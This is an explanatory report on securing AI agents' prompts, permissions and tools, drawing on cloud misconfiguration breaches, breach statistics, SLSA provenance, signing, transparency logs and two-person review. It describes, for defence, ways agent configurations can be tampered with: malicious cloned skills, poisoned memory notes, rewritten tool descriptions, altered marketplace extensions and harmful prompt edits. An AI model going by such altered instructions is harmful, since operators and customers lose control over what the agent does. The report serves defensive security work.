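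## What do cloud misconfiguration breaches show?

Agents haven't been in use long enough to leave much of a record of breaches, but cloud computing has. Companies rent storage and computing power from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and their own staff write the settings that control who can reach their data. Like an agent's configuration, these settings are text that staff can change in minutes, and many teams share responsibility for them. One wrong setting, known as a misconfiguration, can expose a whole system even when the code has no flaw.

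Agents also depend directly on settings of this kind. The refund agent pays customers using a credential, and whoever created that credential chose what it can access and when it expires.

### Capital One: a role that was too broad

The American bank Capital One kept records of its credit card customers and applicants in storage rented from Amazon. An intruder copied those records in March 2019, according to BankersOnline's *Capital One hit with enforcement actions*. Computer Weekly's *Capital One hit with $80m fine by US regulators* reports that the theft affected 106 million people in the US and Canada.

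Prosecutors said that Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, got past a misconfigured firewall and obtained the credentials for the role, or set of permissions, that the bank had assigned to it. The role allowed its user to list and copy files in the bank's storage, which a firewall has little reason to do. Thompson could take so much only because the role was so broad. McKinsey's Lilli had a similar weakness, according to CodeWall, because its search feature could also rewrite prompts.

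Capital One could have narrowed the role's permissions, because Amazon's customers decide what their roles permit. The bank learned of the theft in July 2019, when a stranger emailed to say that its data seemed to be on GitHub. By then, the role had been too broad for nearly four months at least, and possibly much longer.

A US bank regulator, the OCC (2020), fined Capital One 80 million dollars, or about 75 cents for each person affected by the breach. It faulted the bank for moving major systems to the cloud before it had effective ways to assess the risks, and for taking too long to correct the deficiencies. The regulator treated the breach as a failure of management rather than a mistake by one engineer.

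### Microsoft: a download link to everything

In 2020, a Microsoft researcher put a link in a public GitHub repository so that anyone could download some open-source AI models. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a credential that is part of the web address and works for anyone who has it. The token's creator chooses which files it covers, which operations it allows and when it expires.

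This token covered the entire storage account. iTnews' *Token error left Microsoft data exposed* reports that it gave access to 38 terabytes of data and that the exposure lasted from July 2020 until 2023. According to the security firm Wiz, which found the link, the token also let its users overwrite and delete files, so an attacker could have altered the models that other people were downloading. The first version was set to expire in October 2021, but someone extended the date to October 2051.

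Microsoft (2023) advises customers to let such links expire within an hour, but a public download page has to work for months or years. The researcher could instead have put the models in a storage account that held nothing else and made the link read-only. The distant expiry date would then have done little harm.

Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft blocked outside access two days later. Microsoft's scanner had already found the link, but the company had wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. The exposed files included backups of two former employees' computers and their internal messages with colleagues. Microsoft found no exposed customer data, but it didn't say whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link. Tamari, a Wiz researcher, told TechTarget that the link could have been "discovered and exploited by practically anyone".

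### Salesloft Drift: a chat agent's stolen tokens

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for those companies' other systems. An OAuth token lets one service act inside another without the user's password, within the permissions the user has granted. Many of Salesloft's tokens gave access to Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and support cases.

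Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, which dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March 2025. Between March and June, the intruder used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code and add a guest user. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens. In September 2025, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

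Larsen, Lin and colleagues found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that the intruder exported data from Salesforce from 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August. By then the intruder had taken data from hundreds of Salesforce customers' systems (SecurityWeek, *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign*, 2025) and searched it for more passwords and keys.

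One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), was notified of the theft on 23 August. Its stolen support cases contained text that customers had typed, sometimes including credentials. Cloudflare searched the stolen data and found 104 of its own API tokens. It saw no suspicious use of them but replaced them all.

Salesloft initially underestimated the damage, indicating that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email product and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft could revoke the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected other services with their own API keys had to revoke those keys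 themselves.

Salesloft could have limited the theft by restricting access to where it stored the tokens, and each customer could have limited it by reducing what Drift could read. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of IP addresses. A rule rejecting the tokens when they came from any other address would have made them much less useful to a thief.

With the agent's credentials, the intruder could get the data directly, without changing Drift's prompt or misleading its model. Any safeguards in the prompt were therefore irrelevant.

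### How common misconfiguration is

The telecoms company Verizon collects breach cases from almost a hundred contributors each year. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches, mostly from 2025. The report defines a breach as an incident in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have received data, so exposure alone doesn't count. Errors of every kind account for 8% of breaches, down from 12% in the 2025 edition and 25% in the 2024 edition.

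Misconfiguration is only one of those errors. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) defines it as putting a data store on the internet without appropriate access controls. The report lists it second, after misdelivery, which means sending data to the wrong person. If the list is ordered by frequency, misconfiguration made up less than half of the errors, or under about 4% of all breaches.

Google's figures are much higher because they measure how attackers first got in. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) attributes 21% of incidents on its own platform in the second half of 2025 to misconfiguration, down from 29.4% in the first half. Chuvakin's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #12 Is Out!* quotes the previous edition, which reported a decrease of 4.9% from late 2024. For the second half of 2025, Mandiant attributed 7% of the cases it handled across all major cloud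 services to misconfiguration.

Verizon's 2023 *Miscellaneous Errors* chapter attributes 21% of breaches caused by errors to misconfiguration. The 2024 edition puts the share at about 10%, apparently also of breaches caused by errors.

| Dataset | What the percentage is a share of | Misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2023 edition | Breaches caused by errors | 21% |
| Verizon, 2024 edition | Breaches caused by errors | About 10% |
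| Verizon, 2026 edition | All breaches | Probably under 4% |
| Google Cloud, first half of 2025 | Incidents on Google Cloud, by entry route | 29.4% |
| Google Cloud, second half of 2025 | Incidents on Google Cloud, by entry route | 21% |
| Mandiant, second half of 2025 | Mandiant's cases on all major cloud services, by entry route | 7% |

The shares have fallen, but the number of cases may not have. Verizon's 2024 edition contained about five times as many error breaches as the 2023 edition, partly because new contributors sent in their cases. If the 2023 edition had 100 error breaches, 21 of them from misconfiguration, the 2024 edition would have about 500, and 10% of those is 50. Recorded misconfiguration cases would therefore have more than doubled. If the 10% refers to all breaches instead, the increase was even larger.

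Because the categories overlap, Verizon's misconfiguration figure also understates how often bad permissions contribute to breaches. Of the three cases above, only the Microsoft link resembles a misconfiguration in Verizon's sense. Verizon would probably class Capital One as hacking, and it discusses Salesloft Drift as a breach through a third party. Third parties were involved in 48% of breaches in the 2026 edition, and Verizon traces many of the well-known cloud cases among them to weak authentication or excessive permissions.

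Breach records leave out cases that nobody detects. Verizon notes that security researchers find most exposed data stores, and that nobody knows how often someone else copied the data first. The number of recorded cases falls when researchers search less, even if just as many stores are exposed.

No one knows how many configurations are safe, either. A hundred breaches from open data stores would be far more alarming if companies ran a thousand stores than if they ran ten million. The survey of public agent setups by Kapner and colleagues, by contrast, counted risky settings but not breaches. Neither count gives the probability that a particular bad setting will lead to harm.

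### Whether automated checks have reduced errors

Cloud providers now offer many automatic safeguards, including safe default settings, tools that block dangerous settings before they take effect, and scanners that look for mistakes already live. Google Cloud suggests that such safeguards explain why attackers got in through misconfiguration less often in late 2025.

The percentages don't support this very well. In the first half of the year, flaws in software accounted for only 2.9% of the incidents on Google's platform. In the second half, after attackers began exploiting some newly disclosed flaws within days, they accounted for 44.5%. When one category grows that much, every other category's share shrinks, even if the number of cases in it stays the same. Leaving out the software flaws gives misconfiguration these shares of the remaining incidents:

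First half: 29.4 / (100 − 2.9) ≈ 30%

Second half: 21.0 / (100 − 44.5) ≈ 38%

So misconfiguration grew as a share of the incidents that didn't involve software flaws. The number of misconfiguration incidents may still have fallen, but Google gives only percentages, which it says come from a subset of the activity it observed. Google also has an interest in crediting its own safeguards.

Verizon's 2024 chapter also gives safer defaults as the main possible reason for the decline up to then. But it adds that researchers may have been looking less, and that criminals may have begun finding the open stores themselves, in which case the data would count the theft as hacking.

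Microsoft's scanner found the link, but the alert was dismissed, so the check worked without preventing harm. A separate scan that GitHub runs on public code looked only for links to especially sensitive content, such as private keys. After the incident, Microsoft extended that scan to any SAS token that might have excessive permissions or too late an expiry date. This rule is better because a program can read a token's permissions and expiry date without knowing what the files contain.

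Automated checks may have reduced cloud errors, but these datasets can't establish that. A convincing study would compare mistakes per thousand configurations at companies that had switched on a check and at similar companies that had not.

### What operators of agents can borrow

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access that its work requires. It would have limited the damage in all three cases, and it applies unchanged to agents. The refund agent's payment credential should be able to refund the shop's customers but not pay its suppliers. However, the principle is hard to apply once permissions have been granted. In one Verizon dataset on suppliers' cloud systems, companies took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions, compared with about a month for half of the faults in multifactor authentication, which requires a second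 proof of identity at login. One reason, Verizon suggests, is that staff rarely have time to work out which of a cloud system's many detailed permissions are excessive.

The shop has an easier task than a bank, since its agent has three tools. A general office assistant that reads mail, edits files and books travel would be much harder to restrict because nobody knows in advance which files it will need. An operator could start such an agent with little access and add more when a task fails for lack of it. That is slower than granting everything at the start, but it avoids having to find unnecessary permissions later.

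Expiring credentials also work for agents. The shop's payment system could issue a new credential for each approved request, good for one refund of up to 64 dollars on order 5512 within the next ten minutes. A thief could do very little with it. The shop could also give the agent no access to money between refunds.

But expiry protects little if the thief can also take the means of creating new credentials. The tokens that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked included refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Verizon notes that the intruder may also have taken the keys for creating Drift's tokens at will. In that case, shorter expiry times on the access tokens would have barely slowed the intruder. The program that issues the shop's ten-minute credentials would therefore need protection too, ideally by running on a system that the agent can't reach.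 People can also defeat expiry by choosing a date thirty years away, as someone did at Microsoft, so a company needs a maximum that staff can't exceed on their own.

Automated checks suit the parts of a configuration that have definite values, because a program can read those values from the files and test them. Google Cloud recommends an organisation-wide policy that blocks overly permissive firewall rules before they go live. The shop could similarly refuse to release a version of its agent if the refund limit is above 100 dollars, a credential has no expiry date or a tool package has no fixed version.

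Such a check has to run before the change takes effect, and this matters more for agents than for storage. An open data store harms nobody until someone finds it, so a nightly scan can catch many such mistakes in time. The Microsoft link stayed active for almost three years with no known theft. But an extra zero in an agent's refund limit can cost the shop money with the next customer, even without an attacker.

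### Why a prompt is harder to check than an access rule

The software that enforces an access rule always returns the same answer for a given user, action and file, so another program can work out in advance what the rule permits. Such a program could have shown Capital One that its firewall's role was able to read the customer files. A person would still have had to decide whether the firewall needed that access, but would have known that customer files were at stake.

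Nobody can produce a similar account of what a prompt permits. After the edit that shortened the shop's rule to "refund damaged goods on request", a program can detect that the text has changed, or that it no longer contains the word "photograph", but it can't calculate which customers the agent will now pay. Someone could also defeat the word search by accident, by leaving the photograph rule in place and adding a line further down about trusting regular customers.

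A second language model could read every edit and flag the ones that look dangerous. It would probably flag a line as blunt as the one an xAI employee added to Grok's prompt in February 2025. But it might well have missed Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code, which read like a harmless request for brevity. Its classifications would also be predictions, and some would be wrong, whereas a check on an access rule can give a definite answer.

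Operators can avoid part of this problem by moving rules out of the prompt. The shop could make its refund tool reject any claim for damaged goods without a photograph. A program could then confirm that the rule is in force, and no edit to the prompt could remove it. The tool would still accept a photograph of someone else's kettle, so the model or an employee would have to judge whether the photograph shows the customer's own.

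## What can signed provenance prove about a prompt or permission file?

Suppose a program confirms before a release that the refund agent's settings limit refunds to 100 dollars. That check is of little use if the agent loads a different file an hour later. The shop also has to know that the agent is running the file its staff reviewed, and that nobody has altered it since.

Customers usually receive a finished program, not the source code its developers reviewed, so some software companies publish signed records with the program that customers can check before installing it. The same kind of record works for a prompt or a permission file. It can prove that the file hasn't changed since a named person approved it, but not that the person was right to approve it.

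### What SLSA covers

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of industry guidelines against tampering. It groups its requirements into tracks, each covering one part of the supply chain, and a company can adopt a track's levels one at a time. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a Source track to the existing Build track. Tracks for dependencies and for the build environment were still in development.

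The Build track covers the step from source to finished file. At Level 1, provenance exists, but an engineer could write or change it by hand. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing key. An agent's build may be just a script that combines the prompt, tool descriptions and settings into one file, but anyone who can alter that script can alter every agent it produces.

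The Source track concerns how the source itself changes. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels:

| Level | Requirement | What it would mean for the refund prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the source in version control | Every saved prompt has its own identifier |
| 2 | Preserve the history and issue an attestation for each change as it happens | The shop can show who deleted the photograph rule, and when |
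| 3 | Make the system enforce the company's own rules | No prompt goes live until its tests pass, if that is the shop's rule |
| 4 | Require two-party review | One employee can't change the live prompt alone |

At Level 4, if the author edits the text during the review, the reviewers must also approve the final version. An approval for one repository and branch doesn't apply to another. A company may give a trusted program a permanent exception, for example to update dependencies, if no single person can influence the program's code or identity. Meeting these requirements doesn't show how often a second reviewer notices a bad line.

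Two of the track's other rules matter for prompts. The version control system has to record every change to a named reference, which is a movable name such as "main" or "latest". The "production" label in a service like Langfuse is one, so a service that recorded new prompts but not label moves would not meet this rule. A company also has to show that each control has run continuously. If an administrator switches off review for an afternoon, the company can claim that control again only for versions made after review is back on.

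An operator who buys a prompt or skill can read a summary attestation of the source level it meets. The specification lists values for that summary only up to Level 3, apparently an oversight, since the track has a Level 4.

SLSA also maps the points where somebody could interfere with a program, from its producer to its user. The table applies each point to the refund agent.

| Point | Example for the refund agent | What SLSA contributes |
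|---|---|---|
| A. Producer | A skill's author publishes it in order to steal passwords | Nothing direct |
| B. Authoring and review | An employee deletes the photograph rule alone | Two-party review could catch it |
| C. Source management | An intruder takes over the server that holds the prompts | A better-protected source system is a harder target |
| D. Build parameters | Someone releases the agent from an unofficial copy of the source | Provenance names the source really used |
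| E. Build process | An intruder alters the script that assembles the file | Higher Build levels make provenance harder to forge |
| F. Publication | A thief uploads a different file to the place where the agent loads it | The file lacks matching provenance |
| G. Distribution | A marketplace serves an altered copy of an extension | The same |
| H. Selection | An employee installs a clone with a similar name | Nothing direct, but a link to the source can help |
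| I. Use | The payment tool still has its default password | Nothing |

Several cases from earlier sections fit this map. A direct write to Lilli's prompt database would have been interference at point F, and the altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace was interference at point G. If the operator had required a provenance check before loading, it could have exposed both. The Zenity campaign on skills.sh began at point H, when users chose clones, so genuine provenance for those clones would not have hindered the attackers.

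SLSA lists three areas outside its scope. It doesn't assess code quality. It doesn't protect against a producer who intentionally makes malicious software, though it can reduce the risk from insiders at an honest producer. A file's SLSA level also doesn't cover its dependencies, so a photograph skill with excellent provenance could load a library with none.

### Statements, signers, logs and ingredients

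in-toto is a format for signed statements, called attestations, about the steps that produced a piece of software. A program can read them to find out who claims what about a particular file. Each statement has a subject, which identifies the file by its hash, a predicate type, which names the kind of claim, and a predicate, which holds the claim. SLSA's build provenance uses this format, and a company can define further predicate types, such as a record of who reviewed a prompt. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, explain that a valid signature shows that a configured signer produced the statement and that nobody has altered it, but not that the statement is true or that the signer included everything relevant.

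Sigstore helps establish who signed a statement. With older methods, a developer keeps a secret signing key for years and may lose it or have it stolen. Sigstore issues a key that lasts only minutes and ties it to an identity the signer already has, such as a company login or a named build job. The shop can then write a rule that accepts statements only from its own build job, without distributing keys to its staff.

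An intruder who takes over that identity can still sign, and so can one who alters the signing software. *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (2024) addresses the second case, pointing out that a compromised signing tool can pass every identity check while it signs something its user never intended. The paper proposes gathering evidence about the tool from outside the signing environment. In the simplest version, an independent process records the tool's hash, although an intruder with enough access might swap the tool afterward.

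Sigstore also records signatures in a transparency log, an append-only list that anyone with access can check. An auditor can use the log to tell whether somebody has removed or rewritten an old record. These logs usually use a Merkle tree, in which a program hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. Proving that an entry is in a log of N entries takes only about log₂ N hashes, or about 20 for a million entries. But the log's operator could rebuild the whole tree around a false entry, so somebody outside has to keep copies of earlier roots to compare.

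A bill of materials lists the components in a program, and SPDX and CycloneDX are the two common formats. When a researcher reports a flaw in the photograph skill, the shop can search its bills of materials for every agent that includes the skill. SLSA compares a bill of materials to the ingredient list on a food package, and provenance to the hygiene rules and seals that make the list credible. Kainan and Hershman add that neither SPDX nor CycloneDX records which agent session introduced a change or whether a person reviewed it.

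### One signed file for the refund agent

The shop could apply these methods in five steps.

1. A build program collects the exact model identifier, the prompt template, the three tool descriptions, the version of every skill and package, and the permissions, including the limit of 100 dollars. It writes them into one canonical file, with the fields always in the same order and the spacing always the same. Without this rule, two files with the same settings could have different hashes.
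2. The program computes digest = SHA-256(file). SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and its result, the digest, is 256 bits long, usually written as 64 characters. Call this one D1.
3. Staff review the file. The signing service then signs an in-toto statement with D1 as its subject. The predicate names the repository and version that the file came from, the people who proposed and approved it, and the time.
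4. When the agent starts, a separate program, the loader, computes the digest of the file in front of it.
5. The loader starts the agent only if all three of these conditions hold:
   - The digest equals the one in the signed statement.
   - The signature is valid and comes from a signer on the shop's list.
   - The statement and the file satisfy the shop's policy, for example that two people approved this version for this agent.

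Now suppose an intruder changes the refund limit from 100 to 1,000. This adds only one character to the file but changes about half of the digest's 256 bits. The new digest, D2, has no signed statement, so the loader refuses to start the agent. The intruder can't realistically write a harmful file that keeps the digest D1, since any given different file has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching it.

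Next, suppose the web editor rewrites the returns page to promise a refund for any reason. The file holds the page's address and a template placeholder for its text, neither of which has changed, so the digest is still D1. The loader therefore starts the agent, which begins paying claims it would have refused the day before.

| Change | Digest | What the loader does |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder raises the limit | New | Refuses, because no statement matches |
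| The intruder also signs a statement for the new file | New | Refuses, because the signer isn't on the list |
| Two employees properly approve a limit of 1,000 | New | Starts the agent, unless the policy caps the limit |
| Someone puts back last year's approved file | Old, with a valid statement | Starts the agent, unless the policy demands the current version |
| The web editor rewrites the returns page | Still D1 | Starts the agent |
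| A supplier changes the code behind the email tool | Still D1 | Starts the agent |

The row about last year's file resembles Grok's failure in July 2025, when a code update brought back old instructions. If xAI had once approved and signed them, the signature would still have been valid. The shop can prevent this by numbering its releases and having the loader reject any number below the current one. To restore an old prompt, staff would sign it again under a new number.

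The shop could copy the returns page's text into the file at each release, so that every edit to the page would produce a new digest and need approval. That would suit a policy that changes twice a year. If the page changes daily, the loader could use the last approved text whenever the page differs from it, but customers might then read one policy on the website while the agent applied another.

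Signing the file doesn't protect the limit if the payment gateway uses its own separate setting. If somebody raises that setting to 1,000, the gateway allows 1,000 even though the file still contains 100 and its digest is still D1. To prevent this, the gateway has to take its limit from the signed file and make the same checks as the loader. Someone who can edit the loader or its list of signers can also remove the protection without changing the configuration.

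The shop can also assemble the file on two separate machines and compare the digests. If the digests differ, somebody may have tampered with one of the machines. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry meeting where participants proposed this for ordinary programs, but said that few teams can rebuild a program identically every time. An agent's configuration should be much easier to rebuild identically because it is mostly text, provided that the build program leaves out details such as the time of assembly.

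### A pin needs a check on arrival

The loader hashes the file it has received. Checking only the requested version isn't enough, as a disclosure in September 2026 showed. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, named after the flaw it reports, four coding agents recorded a plugin's pinned version without verifying what they had received. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as a single added check that compares the code on disk with the pin and stops if they differ.

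Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had released no fix for GitHub Copilot, and Google said it wouldn't fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found the same when it checked the vendors' pages on 27 September. It also found that the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179, published on 16 June, don't mention the fix. An operator who reads release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install it quickly, and there was no public disclosure for the next three months.

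None of the four vendors had published an advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no CVE number. Companies often search for outdated software by CVE number, so their scanners may not have flagged the old versions.

### What can change while the signature stays valid

A load-time check covers the moment the agent starts. An agent that runs for weeks may start with an approved file and then pick up a new permission rule, as Claude Code can mid-task. The shop could add a run-time check by repeating the verification at the start of each conversation or before each tool call, but that wouldn't cover anything outside the signed file.

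Filled-in variables, such as the customer's name and the returns policy, are one example. For each conversation, the shop could store D1 and a hash of the complete text the model receives. In a later dispute, staff could use the hash to check whether a saved copy of the text was genuine. The hash wouldn't show whether the text was harmless, and it would be useful only if the shop also kept the text, including the personal details in it.

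The agent's memory changes by design. If the agent stores a note that a customer "never needs to send photographs", the note can affect every later conversation with that customer, even though D1 stays the same. The shop can't approve each note in advance without losing most of the benefit of the memory. It could record which session each note came from, so that staff can find and delete the notes from a session that went wrong. It could also exclude the memory from the refund decision.

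Remote tools are harder to cover. In April 2025, *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) called for signatures on the tool descriptions in registries, to prevent tampering after approval. A more detailed proposal, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, would have suppliers sign each tool's description, argument schema and permissions. According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), the agent's software would check the signature when loading the tool and again when calling it, and would refuse a tool that differs from the registry's record. This would stop an intruder from rewriting the email tool's description on the way to the shop. But the signature, like a stored hash of the description, would stay valid if the supplier changed the tool's code, for example to send a copy of every message to someone else.

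*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes an MCP extension that controls which servers an agent may connect to. Other systems would have to monitor those servers continuously for later changes. An operator would need both, since a server that was sound when admitted may not be sound a month later.

The shop can't hash the vendor's model either. The file names an exact version, but the weights and the software that runs them are on the vendor's computers. Chauvin and colleagues' probability checks can reveal that something has changed, but they don't identify the model. Kainan and Hershman describe TRACE, a draft standard for a signed record that would tie the model's identity to a measurement of the running system and a hash of its tool calls. The vendor would have to produce that record, and the shop would have to trust whatever took the measurement.

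A harmful instruction can have flawless provenance. Anthropic reviewed and tested the length limit for Claude Code before releasing it, so a signed record of that release would have been valid and accurate. Behavioural tests are the main way to find such a line, and provenance becomes useful once somebody has found it. If the shop logs the digest with every conversation, it can list exactly which refunds the agent paid under the faulty version, and it knows whom to ask why the line was added.

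### Three proposals for agents

Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to agents. In *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026) built a layer that checks each tool request before signing it. The layer first turns the request into a manifest, M = (Mᵤ, Mₘ, τ). In the kettle refund, Mᵤ would hold the visible task, Mₘ the name of the refund tool and the applicable permissions, and τ the time. The layer checks the manifest against a list of rules and rejects it if it fails any of them. Otherwise, the layer signs the manifest's hash, checks the signature before the tool runs, and adds the manifest to a transparency log.

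The researchers tested this with three models and batches of 100 to 50,000 synthetic manifests, some of which they had deliberately made invalid. In four simulated settings, including finance and healthcare, the layer rejected between 98.7% and 99.4% of the invalid ones, and verification took less than 5 milliseconds on average. At that speed, a shop whose agent made 6,000 tool calls a day would spend about 30 seconds a day on verification. The researchers also switched off one component at a time:

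| Version | Invalid manifests accepted | Replayed requests detected | Completeness of the audit record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Without signing | 18.7% | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| Without time checks | 11.4% | 22.8% | 96.0% |
| Without the log | 1.9% | 98.5% | 42.3% |
| Without canonical encoding | 6.7% | 95.2% | 91.1% |

A replayed request is an old, properly signed one that somebody sends again, such as yesterday's refund for order 5512. Its signature is still valid, so stopping it depends mainly on the time check. The 0.8% that got through the full system almost certainly did so because of errors in the rules and time checks around the signature, since the chance of forging a signature under a typical scheme is around 2⁻¹²⁸. Each operator would have to write and maintain those rules and checks.

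In Jamshidi and colleagues' experiment, only about 80% of verifications succeeded, whatever the batch size. They attribute many of the failures to delays in telling every part of the system that a signing key was no longer valid. It isn't clear how many of the failures were correct rejections of invalid manifests. If none were, a shop with 2,000 refund requests a day would wrongly block about 400. The paper's table of settings also has unfilled entries, including "specify actual implementation" beside the hash function and no figure for the number of runs, so nobody could repeat the experiment exactly.

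Even a perfect version of the layer would not protect the configuration, because it signs only the agent's requests. If someone removed the photograph rule from the prompt, the agent would request refunds that complied with every remaining rule, and the layer would sign them. Jamshidi and colleagues exclude insiders from their threat model and leave real deployments to future work.

The second proposal, *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* by Quessadda-Vial (2026) of the consulting firm PwC, does concern the configuration. Her model treats each prompt, tool, skill and model as a separate item with fixed versions, records how the items depend on one another, and groups them into baselines, which are approved snapshots that nobody can edit. She wrote a reference implementation in Python and adapters that translate agents built with the toolkits LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK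 into the same form.

The dependency records let a program work out what a change affects. Suppose each item has one of three states: unaffected, needs review or blocked. When the email tool changes, the program marks it for review, then marks whatever depends on it, and so on. Marks can only become more severe, so each item can change state at most twice. With six items, the program stops after at most 12 changes, even if some items depend on each other in a circle. Quessadda-Vial proves a general version of this and shows that the final result is unique. Two reviewers at the shop who started from the same change would therefore always get the same list of things to check. The list would be only as good as the recorded dependencies, and it would omit the returns page unless somebody had entered that page as an item.

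She evaluated the translation using governance scenarios and test configurations, and found that it kept the information needed to manage and trace them. She didn't measure whether a company would have fewer harmful changes. She also compared five services for managing prompts and monitoring agents, including Langfuse, and found that none offers an unchangeable baseline for the whole configuration. Snowflake's agent snapshots come close, since they can't be modified either, but they cover only agents built in Snowflake's own service.

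Kainan and Hershman's process evidence records what happened after the agent started. A collector outside the agent's reach logs each session. When the work is finished, the collector signs an in-toto statement that ties the logs to the result, such as a code change or a closed support case. A gate can then block the next step if the statement is missing or a log no longer matches its hash. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing other companies' programs, so their proposal would suit its business.

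One of their four examples is a support agent that reads a ticket and an order, applies the company's policy and settles the case without human involvement. For the kettle, the statement would name the accountable team, the ticket and order 5512, and cite the session's log by its hash. Staff could later check that nobody had edited the log. They couldn't be sure it was complete, because any event that never reached the collector would be missing from it. Signing a statement also doesn't prevent someone from deleting that statement.

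The format requires the name and version of the software that ran the agent, an accountable owner, the result and the times, but the model, the tools and the policies that the agent saw are all optional. A statement could therefore pass verification without recording the system prompt, which the shop would most want to see after a bad refund. An operator who adopts the format should make those optional fields and the configuration digest compulsory in its own policy. Kainan and Hershman, who published the specification, describe the components that would use it but don't report running them.

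So the documented use of all three is limited to experiments, a reference implementation and a published specification. Jamshidi and colleagues note that basic MCP, the common standard, doesn't require signed tool requests. MCP's maintainers have a security interest group, whose first charter dates from June 2026, according to the references in *ProbeID* (2026). Individual suppliers may also run checks. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) cites NVIDIA's documentation for what the company calls "NVIDIA-verified agent skills".

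Ordinary software companies have found signed provenance hard to run even with established tools. Rahman and colleagues describe a September 2025 meeting where ten practitioners from eight organisations discussed their difficulties. Many were unsure how to interpret SLSA's levels. They also struggled with the volume of in-toto and SLSA records, with replacing signing keys, and with verifying records across several systems for as long as old files stay in use. Ten people can't represent an industry, and they met before SLSA version 1.2 came out, but that version added a track, which gives companies more to interpret.

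The refund shop would have an easier time, with one file, one signing service and perhaps a few releases a week. A bank with hundreds of agents would need a shared signing service, a way to withdraw a bad version from all of them at once, and a rule for what happens when verification fails overnight. Stopping the agents would leave customers waiting, but if staff could tell the loader to skip the check, so could an intruder with a staff login.

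## When does a two-person rule stop a bad change?

The refund shop's loader can require approval from two people before starting a file. This makes an attack harder for a thief who has stolen one employee's password, and it gives a colleague the chance to notice a bad edit. How much the rule helps depends mostly on how carefully the colleague reads the edit.

### From nuclear weapons to software

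The US military doesn't let anyone handle a nuclear weapon alone. The National Security Agency (NSA) borrowed the idea in 2013 after Edward Snowden, a contract system administrator, leaked classified files. G5 Cyber Security's *NSA Pilots 2-Person Rule to Thwart Leaks* describes a pilot in which two administrators had to approve any access to highly classified material. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, said that the rule would cover its 1,000 system administrators, according to Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013). He later said that it took two people to enter the server rooms, and that the change would take time because there were some 15,000 sites to fix (Schneier, *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*).

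The NSA took longer than planned to introduce two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms, and in August 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General found that it had only partly done so. Auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. Even if two people had to enter such a room together, either could then reach a server while the other looked away. A software company leaves a similar gap if its repository requires two approvals but the agent reads its prompt from a database that one engineer can edit.

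### What SLSA and Google require

At Source Level 4, SLSA requires that changes to a protected branch be "agreed to by two or more trusted persons prior to submission". A protected branch is a line of development under enforced rules, such as the one from which the shop builds its live agent. A trusted person is a human whom the company has authorised to propose and approve changes. A trusted author counts as one of the two, so an authorised employee's change needs approval from only one other trusted person, while a change by anyone else needs approval from two.

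The two approvals also have to come from two people, not just two accounts. SLSA tells companies to map every account to a person, so that nobody can approve their own change from a second login. SLSA's draft text adds that robot accounts are a common weak point, because someone who controls both a robot account and their own can give both approvals.

SLSA (2025) describes two-party review as controversial in its own community, which had earlier postponed the requirement because members couldn't agree on it. The community returned to it after concluding that it was the strongest control against many kinds of tampering with source code. But a project with a single maintainer has no second person, so the community put the rule at the highest level, and such projects can stop at a lower one. To reduce the burden, it suggests that reviewers focus on security and ignore trivia such as variable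 names. This advice is hard to follow with prompts, because an instruction like "Keep replies short" doesn't look like a security matter but could stop the refund agent from asking for photographs.

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* (2019, last updated May 2024) describes a defence against employees who misuse their access and intruders who steal an employee's login. Borg is the system that runs programs in the company's data centres. At Google, at least one engineer other than the author must approve most code. Before Borg starts a program, it checks that the program meets a policy written for that service. By default, the policy requires that the code come from the company's repository and that a trusted build system can trace it to its source. The program receives the credential it needs to reach other services and their data only if it passes this check.

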